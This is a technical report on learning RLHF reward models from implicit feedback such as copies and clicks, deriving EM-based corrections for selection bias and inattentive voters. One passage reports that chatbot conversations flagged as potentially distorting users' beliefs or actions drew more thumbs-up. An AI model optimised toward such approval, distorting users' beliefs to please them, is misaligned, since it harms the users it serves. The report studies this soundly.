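# Learning reward models from clicks and other implicit feedback: objectives that correct for noise and selection bias

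## Reward models, implicit feedback and why silence is not dislike

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people like the response. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique best known from the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores each one, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

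No person reads the responses in that last step, so the reward model's errors pass into the chatbot, as *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Developers also train on synthetic data and on problems whose answers a program can check. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) still describes human feedback as central to the process.

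The usual raw material is comparisons. An annotator sees two responses, A and B, to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard reward model gives them scores r_A and r_B and assumes that the annotator picks A with probability

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Training then uses maximum likelihood, which means it looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so anything that raises or lowers the scores of both responses to a prompt equally cancels out, but such effects don't cancel in clicks on single responses.

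### What it costs to ask

Comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert prices a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars, with the data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) project, each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate and cost 10 to 70 cents, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for roughly nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a higher cost, $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of samples it yielded. Developers also have to keep buying comparisons, because they work best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it, and that model keeps changing.

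Low price alone doesn't justify using clicks, though, because labels from a language model are cheap too. Banerjee and colleagues had one language model write responses and another judge them, for one to two cents a pair. At every budget where they tried both sources, the synthetic labels did at least as well as the human ones. Human labels pulled ahead only at 13,000 dollars, and then only on the helpfulness task and for two of the three models they trained. But an AI judge can't supply the opinions of the people who use the product. Paid annotators may not supply them either. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that annotators working from written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users.

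Most users don't give feedback when asked. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant, and found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. They attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% of users for chatbots generally, along with earlier evidence that asking too often makes people less satisfied. Side-by-side comparisons take even more effort, since the user has to read two answers instead of one.

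Implicit feedback is any trace of what a user did with a response, such as clicking on it, copying it or sharing it, and it can be collected without asking the user anything. Search engines and recommender systems have trained on clicks for decades. A chatbot's log costs almost nothing to collect, and it records real users doing real tasks with responses from the deployed model. But it contains less feedback than a search log. Chang and colleagues note that people seldom follow the links a chatbot gives them, so many of these products record almost no clicks in the narrow sense. Copying a response is a more natural example, so the rest of this report uses it.

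### Notation

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ImplicitRM. The paper describes what happens to a prompt-response pair x with three variables, each 0 or 1.

- Y*, the preference, is 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not. Nobody observes it directly.
- T, the action, is 1 if the user is disposed to act on this response should it please, and 0 if not.
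- Y, the observed feedback, is 1 if the log shows a copy and 0 if it doesn't.

The basic model ties them together:

Y = Y* × T.

A user copies a response only if they like it and are also disposed to copy it, so both hidden variables are known when Y = 1. When Y = 0, there are three possibilities: the user liked the response but wasn't disposed to copy it, disliked it but would have copied one they liked, or disliked it and wouldn't have copied any response.

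Two probabilities do most of the work. The first is p(x), the true probability that a user likes x. The second is the feedback propensity e(x), the probability that a user who likes x leaves feedback on it:

p(x) = P(Y* = 1 | x) and e(x) = P(T = 1 | Y* = 1, x).

A hat marks an estimate, so p̂(x) is the reward model's output and ê(x) is an estimated propensity. The definition of e(x) matches the one in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), which comes from the study of positive-unlabelled (PU) learning: learning a classifier from some known positives and a remainder that mixes positives and negatives. As that paper stresses, the propensity concerns positives only. From the definitions, the probability of seeing a copy is

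P(Y = 1 | x) = p(x) e(x).

This is simply the chance of liking times the chance of copying given liking. It doesn't require T and Y* to be independent.

### The loss one wants and the loss one can compute

If every preference were known, training a reward model on single responses would be ordinary classification. With N logged pairs, the ideal objective is the binary cross-entropy

L_ideal = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ* log p̂(xᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ*) log(1 − p̂(xᵢ)) ].

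A liked response adds −log p̂ to the loss, a term that is small when the model's score p̂ is near 1. A disliked response adds −log(1 − p̂), which is small when p̂ is near 0. Suppose many users see the same x, and each likes it with probability p. The average loss on x is then −p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂). Setting the derivative with respect to p̂ to zero gives p̂ = p, so the score that minimizes the loss is the true probability of liking.

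But Y* is hidden. The easy way out is to put Y in its place and count every response without feedback as disliked. This gives the naive objective:

L_naive = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ log p̂(xᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − p̂(xᵢ)) ].

Han and colleagues used this naive objective to train a reward model for Meta's chatbot, with a heart reaction as the positive signal. The same calculation as before now gives p̂ = p × e. The model learns to predict how often people copy a response, which depends on both how much they like it (p) and how readily they copy that kind of response (e).

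Subtracting one average loss from the other shows where the damage comes from. For a given x,

average of L_naive − average of L_ideal = p(1 − e) log( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ).

The factor p(1 − e) is the share of users who like the response but give no feedback. The logarithm rises with p̂, so the whole term adds a penalty on high scores that is heaviest where silent approval is most common. Pan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the naive loss equals the correct loss plus a term weighted by how often the feedback doesn't match the preference.

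### Three separate faults

Implicit feedback has three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Implicit feedback contains no certain negatives. Hu, Koren and Volinsky note in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that purchases and television viewing habits give little evidence of what people dislike. Similarly, someone who reads a helpful answer and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who found it useless. This problem alone need not change how responses are ranked. Suppose users copied 30% of the responses they liked, whatever the response, and none of the others. A naive score that counted every uncopied response as disliked would then be 0.3 × p(x), where p(x) is the probability that response x is liked. All the scores would be too low, but better-liked responses would still rank higher.

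Selection bias distorts the ranking of responses because e(x) differs from one response to another. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives the example of a sponsored search advertisement, where the chance of a click depends partly on its position on the page. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues contrast factual questions, where users copy good answers into their notes, with open conversation, where they rarely copy anything however much they enjoy it. Collecting more data does not correct the bias, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the product p(x)e(x).

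Feedback noise is feedback that contradicts the user's preference, as when a thumb slips on a phone screen. The basic model, Y = Y* × T, rules it out, so a copy proves that the user liked the response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave mistaken clicks to later work. Pan and colleagues allow for errors in both directions, with one rate for positive preferences recorded as negative feedback and another for the reverse. The first rate also covers silent approval and equals 1 − e(x) in the notation used here. The basic model sets the second rate to zero, and when it is higher, positive feedback is uncertain too.

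### A worked example

An invented example illustrates the contrast between facts and conversation. Suppose users copy only answers they like. They like 60% of factual answers and copy 80% of those, so they copy 48% of all factual answers. They like 90% of conversational replies but copy only 10% of those, so they copy 9% of all conversational replies.

| Out of 1,000 responses | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
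|---|---|---|
| Liked | 600 | 900 |
| Liked and copied | 480 | 90 |
| Liked but not copied | 120 | 810 |
| Disliked | 400 | 100 |
| Not copied, in total | 520 | 910 |
| Share of the uncopied that users liked | 23% | 89% |

With the ideal objective, the reward model would score factual answers 0.6 and conversational replies 0.9. With the naive objective, it scores them 0.48 and 0.09, so factual answers score more than five times as high even though users like them less.

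The last row of the table shows why. Silence is fair evidence of dislike after a factual answer, but hardly any evidence after a conversational reply, where 89% of silent users were pleased, compared with 90% of users overall. The naive objective labels silence "disliked" in both cases.

A bigger model or a longer training run would not fix this. If a reward model correctly scores conversational replies at 0.9, its average naive loss on them is 2.10 (using natural logarithms). Lowering the score to 0.09 reduces the loss to 0.30, so the optimizer moves the model away from the correct score, and a better optimizer does so faster. Under the ideal objective, the loss is 0.33 at a score of 0.9 and 2.18 at 0.09. The naive objective harms the chatbot when either a conversational or a factual reply would suit the prompt. For example, if someone writes that they slept badly before an exam, a chatbot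 trained on the naive scores would learn to send a list of facts about sleep instead of a warm reply.

### What "unbiased" means

The remedy that most of this literature looks for is an unbiased objective: one that uses only the observed feedback, yet on average equals the ideal objective. Formally, for any fixed reward model p̂,

E[ L(p̂) ] = L_ideal(p̂),

where E is the average over the randomness of the feedback. One can picture the same users reading the same responses over and over, with the same likes and dislikes each time, while chance decides afresh who bothers to copy. Each repetition yields a different log and so a different value of L. Unbiasedness means that these values average out to L_ideal. (Some proofs treat the preferences as random too, and then average over them on both sides.) *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* (2024) states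 the same requirement for recommender systems: the expected value over all possible observations has to match the ideal loss exactly. The naive objective fails it by the extra term derived above.

An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate, because it is only guaranteed to be right on average over many possible logs, and a developer has one log. Suppose a developer knows that users copy 10% of the conversational replies they like, and so estimates the number of likes as ten times the number of copies. This estimate is unbiased. If users like 18 of 20 replies, there is about a 15% chance that they copy none, which gives an estimate of 0% liked. One copy gives 50%, two give 100%, and three give an impossible 150%. The estimates average 90%, the true figure, but none of them equals it. The error would be small with a million replies, but smaller propensities require more data to bring it down.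 *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) reports that a deliberately biased version of its own unbiased objective performed better, because a small bias greatly reduced this kind of scatter.

A loss that matches L_ideal on average isn't necessarily fair, because the probability p(x) pools everyone who sees x. If nine users in ten enjoy a joke and the tenth finds it insulting, 0.9 is the correct score, and the tenth user's objection has no further effect. People who use the chatbot all day also contribute more pairs to the log than people who use it once a month. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar, 2025) lists differences in preference between users and confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent difficulties of learning reward models from such data, and matching L_ideal on average does not remove either.

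What users like may not be good for them. Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had chosen to rate. Conversations flagged as having a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the sample overall. The raters selected themselves, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the finding doesn't show that users preferred the distorting response to a better one. Still, L_ideal treats approval as the target regardless of the reason for it. Approval was well below the overall rate in conversations with signs, often including expressions of regret, that the user had acted or judged against their own values, but it remained above that rate where the transcript suggested that the user had come to believe something false.

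## Deriving the likelihood objective step by step

The naive objective always treats a lack of feedback as dislike. Wang and colleagues instead assign a probability to each way a log entry could have arisen, and train the reward model to maximize the probability of the whole log. This is maximum likelihood, as with annotators' comparisons, except that the preference behind each entry is now hidden.

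### The four hidden groups

Preference Y* and action T can each be 0 or 1, so every prompt-response pair in the log belongs to one of four groups.

| Group | Y* | T | Y | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, active | 1 | 1 | 1 | Copies a good factual answer |
| Disliked, active | 0 | 1 | 0 | Leaves a bad factual answer, but would have copied a good one |
| Liked, passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | Enjoys a conversation and copies nothing |
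| Disliked, passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finds a conversation dull and copies nothing |

The "disliked, active" group is odd because a user who dislikes a response copies nothing, whether active or not. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* offers a medical parallel. Doctors test healthy patients as well as ill ones, but the records may keep only the positive results. A healthy patient who took the test corresponds to the "disliked, active" group, because the test happened but the records don't show it. For a chatbot, T is only a disposition, and no event corresponds to it when the user dislikes the response.

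### The likelihood of the log

The derivation makes two assumptions. First, among people who see the same pair x, those who like the response and those who dislike it are equally disposed to act; that is, T and Y* are independent given x. Second, x has no further effect on the feedback Y once T and Y* are fixed, which the rule Y = Y* × T already guarantees.

Independence turns the probability of each group into a simple product:

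- liked, active: p̂ ê
- disliked, active: (1 − p̂) ê
- liked, passive: p̂ (1 − ê)
- disliked, passive: (1 − p̂)(1 − ê)

Here ê estimates the probability that T = 1 for anyone who sees x. The feedback propensity e(x) was defined only for people who like x, but under independence it equals this probability.

The probability of a copy is p̂ê. The other three products add up to 1 − p̂ê, the probability of silence. Averaged over N log entries, the log-likelihood is therefore

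ℓ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Yᵢ log(p̂ᵢ êᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ êᵢ) ].

With its sign reversed, this is the naive objective with p̂ê in place of p̂. The product now has to match the rate of copying, and p̂ no longer has to do so alone. For conversational replies, which users copy 9% of the time, the correct score of 0.9 fits perfectly as long as ê is 0.1. (So does a score of 0.1 with ê at 0.9, and the likelihood alone cannot choose between them.)

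Direct maximization of ℓ is tractable here because the sum over hidden states has only three terms and simplifies to 1 − p̂ê, which a computer can easily evaluate and differentiate. Wang and colleagues call it intractable because it depends on hidden variables, which is often true of models with many hidden states. Their derivation through a lower bound is still useful because it splits the problem into two ordinary classification problems and shows what each silent user contributes to the reward model.

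### A lower bound from Jensen's inequality

Take one log entry, and let q be any set of probabilities over the groups that could have produced it. Write P_g for the probability of group g from the list above. Multiplying and dividing by q_g gives

log P(Y | x) = log Σ_g q_g (P_g / q_g) ≥ Σ_g q_g log(P_g / q_g) = Σ_g q_g log P_g + H(q).

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. The entropy of q, H(q) = −Σ_g q_g log q_g, measures how evenly q spreads its probability.

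The gap between the bound and the true log-probability depends on q. Suppose a user stays silent after a conversational reply, with p̂ = 0.9 and ê = 0.1. The true log-probability is log 0.91, or about −0.09. If q gives each of the three silent groups a probability of one third, the bound is about −1.31. If q gives each group its actual share of silent users, the bound equals the true log-probability. In general, the gap is zero when q is the posterior, meaning the probability of each group given the feedback and the current p̂ and ê.

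Wang and colleagues therefore set q to the posterior. They drop H(q), which is constant while q is fixed, and maximize the average of log P_g, weighted by the posterior.

This suggests a procedure that alternates between two steps. The first computes the posterior from the current models, and the second holds that posterior fixed and adjusts the models to raise the bound. The bound equals ℓ when the second step begins and never exceeds it, so raising the bound by some amount raises ℓ by at least as much. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization (EM).

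### What silence implies

For a silent user, the posterior of each group is its product divided by 1 − p̂ê:

- φ(liked, passive) = p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê)
- φ(disliked, active) = (1 − p̂)ê / (1 − p̂ê)
- φ(disliked, passive) = (1 − p̂)(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê)

With the true probabilities from the running example, these give:

| | Factual answers (p = 0.6, e = 0.8) | Conversational replies (p = 0.9, e = 0.1) |
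|---|---|---|
| Probability of silence | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Liked, passive | 0.12 / 0.52 = 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.91 = 0.89 |
| Disliked, active | 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62 | 0.01 / 0.91 = 0.01 |
| Disliked, passive | 0.08 / 0.52 = 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.10 |

The "liked, passive" figures match the shares of silent users who were pleased in the earlier table, and each silent user now counts as that fraction of a satisfied one. Setting ê = 1 gives the naive objective, where everyone who likes a response copies it and the "liked, passive" group is empty.

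The published formulas also add a small constant ε to each numerator and 3ε to the denominator. This prevents division by zero when p̂ and ê both approach 1, and pulls each of the three probabilities slightly towards one third. With ε = 0.01, the 0.89 would become 0.87.

Anyone implementing the method should check which version of the paper they have. The conference version has the formulas above. The version Wang and colleagues posted in March 2026, with "Implicit Preference Data" in its title, has different formulas for "liked, passive" and "disliked, active", and with those the three probabilities don't add up to 1.

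### Two losses and a training loop

The logarithm of each group's probability splits into a part that contains only p̂ and a part that contains only ê. The bound therefore splits into two separate losses. The preference loss, which trains the reward model, is

L_pref = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ wᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ) ],

where w is 1 after a copy and φ(liked, passive) after silence. This has the form of the ideal objective, with the probability w standing in for the unknown preference Y*. Wang and colleagues prove that it is unbiased when the weights equal the true posteriors.

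The paper writes the weight on dislike as a sum over both "disliked" groups, but the sum simplifies:

φ(disliked, active) + φ(disliked, passive) = (1 − p̂)(ê + 1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê) = (1 − p̂) / (1 − p̂ê).

For a silent user, this equals 1 − w. The number of dissatisfied users who would have copied a better response does not affect the reward model.

That split affects only the propensity loss:

L_prop = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ vᵢ log êᵢ + (1 − vᵢ) log(1 − êᵢ) ],

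where v is 1 after a copy and φ(disliked, active) after silence. It is the probability that the user was disposed to act.

The running example shows that the true probabilities are a stable solution, meaning that another round of updates would leave them unchanged. Of 1,000 factual answers, 480 were copied and 520 were not. With the weights applied, the uncopied answers count as 520 × 0.23 ≈ 120 likes. Adding the 480 copied answers gives 600 likes, so the best p̂ is 0.6. The uncopied answers also count as 520 × 0.62 ≈ 320 active users. Adding the same 480 gives 800, so the best ê is 0.8.

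To apply this to text, Wang and colleagues join the prompt and response and run them through a pretrained language model whose parameters stay fixed. The model's internal vector at the last token serves as a numerical summary of the pair. Two small neural networks take this vector as input, and one outputs p̂ while the other outputs ê. Training then repeats the following steps on one batch of log entries after another:

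1. Compute p̂ and ê for every entry in the batch.
2. Compute the posterior probabilities of the groups.
3. Apply a stop-gradient to these probabilities, so that the software treats them as constants in what follows.
4. Compute L_pref and L_prop.
5. Take one gradient step on each loss, adjusting the reward network with L_pref and the propensity network with L_prop.

The stop-gradient is essential because the weights depend on p̂. Without it, the optimizer could reduce the loss by changing the weights, which serve as its targets. For example, a reward model that scored every response 1 would make every w equal to 1 and reduce the preference loss to zero. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out this degenerate solution for a loss with the same weights in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*.

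With the stop-gradient in place, the loop turns out to be simpler than it looks. For a silent user, the slope of the bound with respect to p̂ is

w/p̂ − (1 − w)/(1 − p̂) = (1 − ê)/(1 − p̂ê) − 1/(1 − p̂ê) = −ê/(1 − p̂ê).

This is also the slope of log(1 − p̂ê), the silent user's term in the original log-likelihood. For a copy, both slopes are 1/p̂. The slopes with respect to ê also match. Ignoring ε, each pass through the loop therefore takes the same step as ordinary gradient descent on −ℓ. The four groups are useful for explaining the update, but a developer could compute it without them in one line of code, by feeding p̂ê into a standard cross-entropy loss.

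EM can be slow where people rarely leave feedback, because most of the data is then silence, and the weight on silence is close to the current estimate p̂. Suppose ê for conversational replies is already correct at 0.1, but p̂ starts at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The weight on silence is then 0.47, and refitting p̂ gives 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.47 = 0.52. Progress slows further near the answer, where each complete round removes only about 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 63 rounds. For factual answers, with ê correct at 0.8, each round removes about 62% of the remaining error.

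### The same weights in SAR-EM

The weights w predate ImplicitRM. They appeared in 2018 in a PU-learning algorithm called SAR-EM. SAR stands for "selected at random", the assumption that a positive example's chance of being labeled may depend on its features. It relaxes the more common "selected completely at random" (SCAR) assumption that every positive has the same chance. Here, a positive is a response the user likes, and it is labeled if the user copies it.

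Bekker and colleagues have one hidden variable where ImplicitRM has two. A silent user either liked the response or didn't, and the algorithm never asks whether a dissatisfied user was disposed to act. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a silent user liked it as

p̂(1 − ê) / (1 − p̂ê),

which is ImplicitRM's weight exactly, apart from ε. SAR-EM gets there without assuming that T and Y* are independent, since it defines the propensity only for people who like the response.

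Each round of SAR-EM then fits two classifiers. The preference classifier receives every silent example twice, once as liked with weight w and once as disliked with weight 1 − w, which amounts to minimizing L_pref. The propensity classifier receives every example once, labeled as copied or not and also weighted by w. A silent example therefore affects the propensity classifier in proportion to how likely it is that the user liked the response.

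Bekker and colleagues first train the preference classifier by treating every unlabelled example as negative, then use its output to initialize the propensity classifier. They stop training when both the log-likelihood and the propensities have settled, because the log-likelihood can level off while the propensities are still changing.

SAR-EM also lets the propensity depend only on certain features, which the analyst has to name in advance. Without this restriction, a missing label could always be explained by either a low propensity or a low chance of being positive. The restriction is natural when, for example, the people assigning labels never had access to some of the features. ImplicitRM drops it and gives both networks the same complete summary of the prompt and response.

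A propensity of 1 everywhere, combined with a classifier that predicts which examples have labels, explains the data perfectly, but this is the same solution the naive objective gives. To avoid it, the original algorithm in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* multiplies every propensity by a constant below 1 before computing the weights, so silence counts less against an answer. With a constant of 0.9, the weight for a silent factual answer in the running example would rise from 0.23 to 0.30. This safeguard therefore pushes scores up even when the propensities were already correct.

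### RecRec and the step to four groups

The four groups come from work on recommender systems. *ReCRec* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same equation, Y = Y* × T, but T records whether the user was exposed to an item. The method has one module for preference, one for exposure and one that computes the posterior over the four cases. Its formulas match ImplicitRM's, including the smoothing constant, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a prior belief about the case probabilities. Wang and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with the original proof of the unbiasedness theorem.

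The hidden variable means something different for chatbots than it did for shops. In a shop it is exposure, since people never see most of the catalogue, and a website could at least partly record what they see. Chatbot users almost always see the reply, so the hidden variable is instead their disposition to copy it, which no log could record for a reply they disliked.

Lin and colleagues also insist that the exposure module should differ from the preference module and draw on prior knowledge about exposure. They tried two designs. One gives each item a single exposure probability for all users. The other lets exposure vary with user and item, but penalizes estimates that deviate from the square root of the item's relative popularity. Neither design is easy to apply to chatbots, because a generated response usually appears in the log only once and has no popularity of its own.

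RecRec is more stable than simpler corrections. Scaling up rare feedback can make an estimate erratic. In the example of multiplying copies by ten, the estimate for one conversational reply is either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The posterior weight is either 0.89 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and both average 0.9. Lin and colleagues prove a general bound on the variance, which follows because the weights always lie between 0 and 1. However, scaling up copies requires only the propensity, while the posterior weight also requires p, which training is supposed to find.

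RecRec's experiments used three public datasets that pair ordinary ratings with ratings from a randomized experiment. The models were trained on the ordinary ratings, with those above three treated as positive feedback, and tested on the randomized ones. On a measure of ranking quality for the top five recommendations, where 1 is perfect, the user-and-item version scored 0.687, 0.595 and 0.398, while the best competing method scored 0.674, 0.558 and 0.393. The gains are consistent across the datasets, though modest on two of them. Because they come from a method with a restricted exposure module, they are weak evidence for ImplicitRM's unrestricted one.

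### How the propensity updates differ

SAR-EM and ImplicitRM weight preferences identically but differ in how they use disliked responses to fit the propensity. SAR-EM ignores them. ImplicitRM adds a term for them, which for one silent user is

−(1 − w) [ ê_old log ê + (1 − ê_old) log(1 − ê) ],

where ê_old is the estimate that produced the weights. This term is smallest when ê equals ê_old, so disliked responses contribute no new information about propensity. They only hold the estimate close to where it was.

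Suppose each round fits both models completely, using only the factual answers, and that p̂ and ê both start at 0.5. Each silent group then gets a weight of one third. In both algorithms, p̂ becomes 0.48 + 0.52/3 = 0.65. SAR-EM divides the 480 copies by the 653 presumed likes and gets ê = 0.73, while ImplicitRM divides the 653 presumed active users by all 1,000 and gets ê = 0.65. The product of SAR-EM's estimates is already 0.48, the observed rate of copying, so further rounds don't change them. The product of ImplicitRM's estimates is 0.43. Further rounds raise both estimates to 0.69, which brings their product to 0.48.

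Neither algorithm finds the true values, 0.6 and 0.8, because all three pairs fit the copying rate equally well. Only other kinds of response, restrictions on the models or the starting point can favor one pair over the others.

As published, however, ImplicitRM doesn't fit the models completely in each round. It takes one gradient step and then recomputes the weights. Each step starts with ê equal to ê_old, so the slope of the extra term is zero and the propensity step is the same as SAR-EM's. In practice, then, ImplicitRM differs from a gradient-based SAR-EM in using language-model representations and leaving the propensity unrestricted, rather than in its objective.

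### Choices between two responses

Wang and colleagues derive their objective for single responses, but the same steps work when a product shows two responses, A and B, and records which one the user picks. The standard Bradley-Terry reward model gives the probability of picking A as σ(r_A − r_B). Some users may pick neither, but if the chance of picking at all doesn't depend on which response is better, it cancels out of the likelihood for those who do pick.

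The standard model doesn't account for users who pick a response without reading. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the model assumes each annotator values the two responses with some personal bias and always picks the one they value more. The randomness comes from differences in annotators' biases. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting.

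To allow for this, let R be a hidden variable that is 1 if the user read both responses and 0 if not. Let a be the probability that R = 1, and let d be the probability that a user who didn't read both picks A. Then

P(A) = a σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − a) d.

Suppose the reward gap between responses A and B is 2, so that 88% of careful readers would pick A. If 60% of users read both responses and the rest pick at random, A gets 73% of the votes. Fitting a standard reward model to these votes would give a gap of 0.99, about half the true one.

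Jensen's inequality now applies with R as the hidden variable. Write r_c and r_u for the rewards of the chosen and unchosen responses, and d_c for the default probability of the chosen one (d for A, 1 − d for B). The posterior probability that the user read both is

ρ = a σ(r_c − r_u) / [ a σ(r_c − r_u) + (1 − a) d_c ].

The bound splits into three losses, one for each part of the model:

- for the rewards, −(1/N) Σ ρ log σ(r_c − r_u)
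- for attention, −(1/N) Σ [ ρ log a + (1 − ρ) log(1 − a) ]
- for the default, −(1/N) Σ (1 − ρ) log d_c

Training alternates as before. Each iteration computes ρ from the current estimates, applies a stop-gradient, and takes a step on each loss. The reward loss is the usual comparison loss, except that each vote is weighted by the probability that the voter read both responses.

A copy proved that the user liked the response, but a user can vote either way without having read both responses. In the example above, a vote for A gets a weight of 0.73 and a vote for B only 0.26, since a careful reader would seldom choose B. The model discounts votes that contradict its current rewards, which filters out careless votes if those rewards are right. If they are wrong early in training, the model discounts the votes that would correct them, so it would be prudent to start with equal weights and introduce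 ρ gradually.

A default that depends only on position would discard evidence from people who read only the left-hand response and pick it because it is good enough. Their choice still depends on that response's quality.

In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) models the log-odds of picking A as η + β(r_A − r_B), where β measures attention to the pair and η is a default tendency. Low attention shrinks the effect of the reward gap, and users are not divided into readers and non-readers. If they were, with 60% reading and the rest choosing at random, no response could win more than 80% of votes, however much better it was. In Xing's model, a large enough gap produces near-unanimity whenever β is above zero. Votes on pairs where one response is plainly broken could help show which model is closer to the truth.

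Uneven attention can change the order of the learned rewards as well as shrink the gaps between them. Xing constructs a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, 60% of voters prefer the best to the middle one, 60% prefer the best to the worst, and 88% prefer the middle one to the worst, because that last difference is easy to notice. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, yet a standard reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks the middle response first, because its large win over the worst raises its learned reward so much.

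Xing found cyclic patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, another public comparison site. The patterns go beyond sampling noise, and no single set of rewards can reproduce them. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so would differences in voters' tastes.

Adding a variable for attention isn't enough to recover the true rewards. If a is 0 and d equals the observed vote share for each pair, the model fits any set of votes perfectly and the rewards can be anything. Xing proves more generally that in the η and β model with unrestricted defaults, any rewards and any levels of attention fit the votes.

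Economists face the same problem when shoppers overlook some of the products on offer. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) notes that classical choice models fail to identify preferences in this case, and describes earlier work that measured attention separately, with eye-tracking or surveys. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) shows that choices can reveal both preferences and consideration under certain conditions, for instance when each alternative has an observed characteristic that varies separately from those of the others.

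A comparison site can find a lower bound on the share of inattentive voters by randomizing which response appears on the left. If the default depends only on position, swapping the two responses changes A's share of the vote by (1 − a)(2d − 1), where d is the chance that an inattentive voter picks the left-hand response. The rewards cancel out of this difference. Since 2d − 1 can't exceed 1, a gain of 20 percentage points from appearing on the left implies that at least 20% of voters didn't read both responses.

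## What the unbiasedness proof shows and what it assumes

ImplicitRM's preference loss, L_pref, replaces each hidden preference Y* with a weight w, which is 1 if the user copied the response and φ(liked, passive) if the user gave no feedback. Wang and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that L_pref is an unbiased estimator of L_ideal if the estimated probabilities of the four groups equal the true posteriors.

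### The proof line by line

The proof starts by adding up the two groups that like the response:

φ(liked, active) + φ(liked, passive) = P(Y* = 1 | Y, x).

So w is the probability that this user liked the response, given the logged data. The two "disliked" groups add up to 1 − w in the same way.

The next step averages w over the feedback. After a copy w is 1, and after silence it is the share of silent users who were pleased, so

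E[w | x] = P(Y = 1 | x) × 1 + P(Y = 0 | x) × P(Y* = 1 | Y = 0, x) = p(x).

This is the law of total probability. Everyone who likes a response either copies it or stays silent, and the sum counts both.

Finally, w enters L_pref only as a multiplier, so we can replace w with its average. The average loss on x is then −p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂), which equals the average of the ideal loss.

The running example confirms the arithmetic:

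- factual answers: 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.23 = 0.60
- conversational replies: 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.89 = 0.90

The last line of the published proof is slightly too strong, because it equates an average over all possible preferences with L_ideal for the particular preferences in the log. For a user who likes a factual answer, Y* is 1, but w averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.85. For a user who dislikes it, Y* is 0, but w is always 0.23. These errors cancel only when averaged across users, since 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.23 = 0.60. The difference hardly matters in a long log, because the share of pleased users settles near p(x), but it would matter to anyone who used w to judge one person's reaction.

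*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced the method of entering each unlabeled example twice, which SAR-EM later adopted. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves the same unbiasedness result in a short lemma.

### Three assumptions

The theorem and the formulas behind it rest on three assumptions:

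1. A copy always means that the user liked the response.
2. Preference and action are independent given the text.
3. The estimated group probabilities are the true ones.

The first justifies setting w to 1 after a copy, which is too high if people sometimes copy by mistake.

The second assumption is unnecessary for the reward model. None of the steps above uses it, and it only helps to derive the formulas for the groups. Suppose people who dislike a factual answer are also less disposed to copy than people who like it. The log doesn't record their disposition, because they copy nothing either way. One could randomly reassign their dispositions to make T and Y* independent without changing any preference or log entry. The weight on silence therefore remains correct as long as e(x) describes the people who like the response, which is how SAR-EM defines it.

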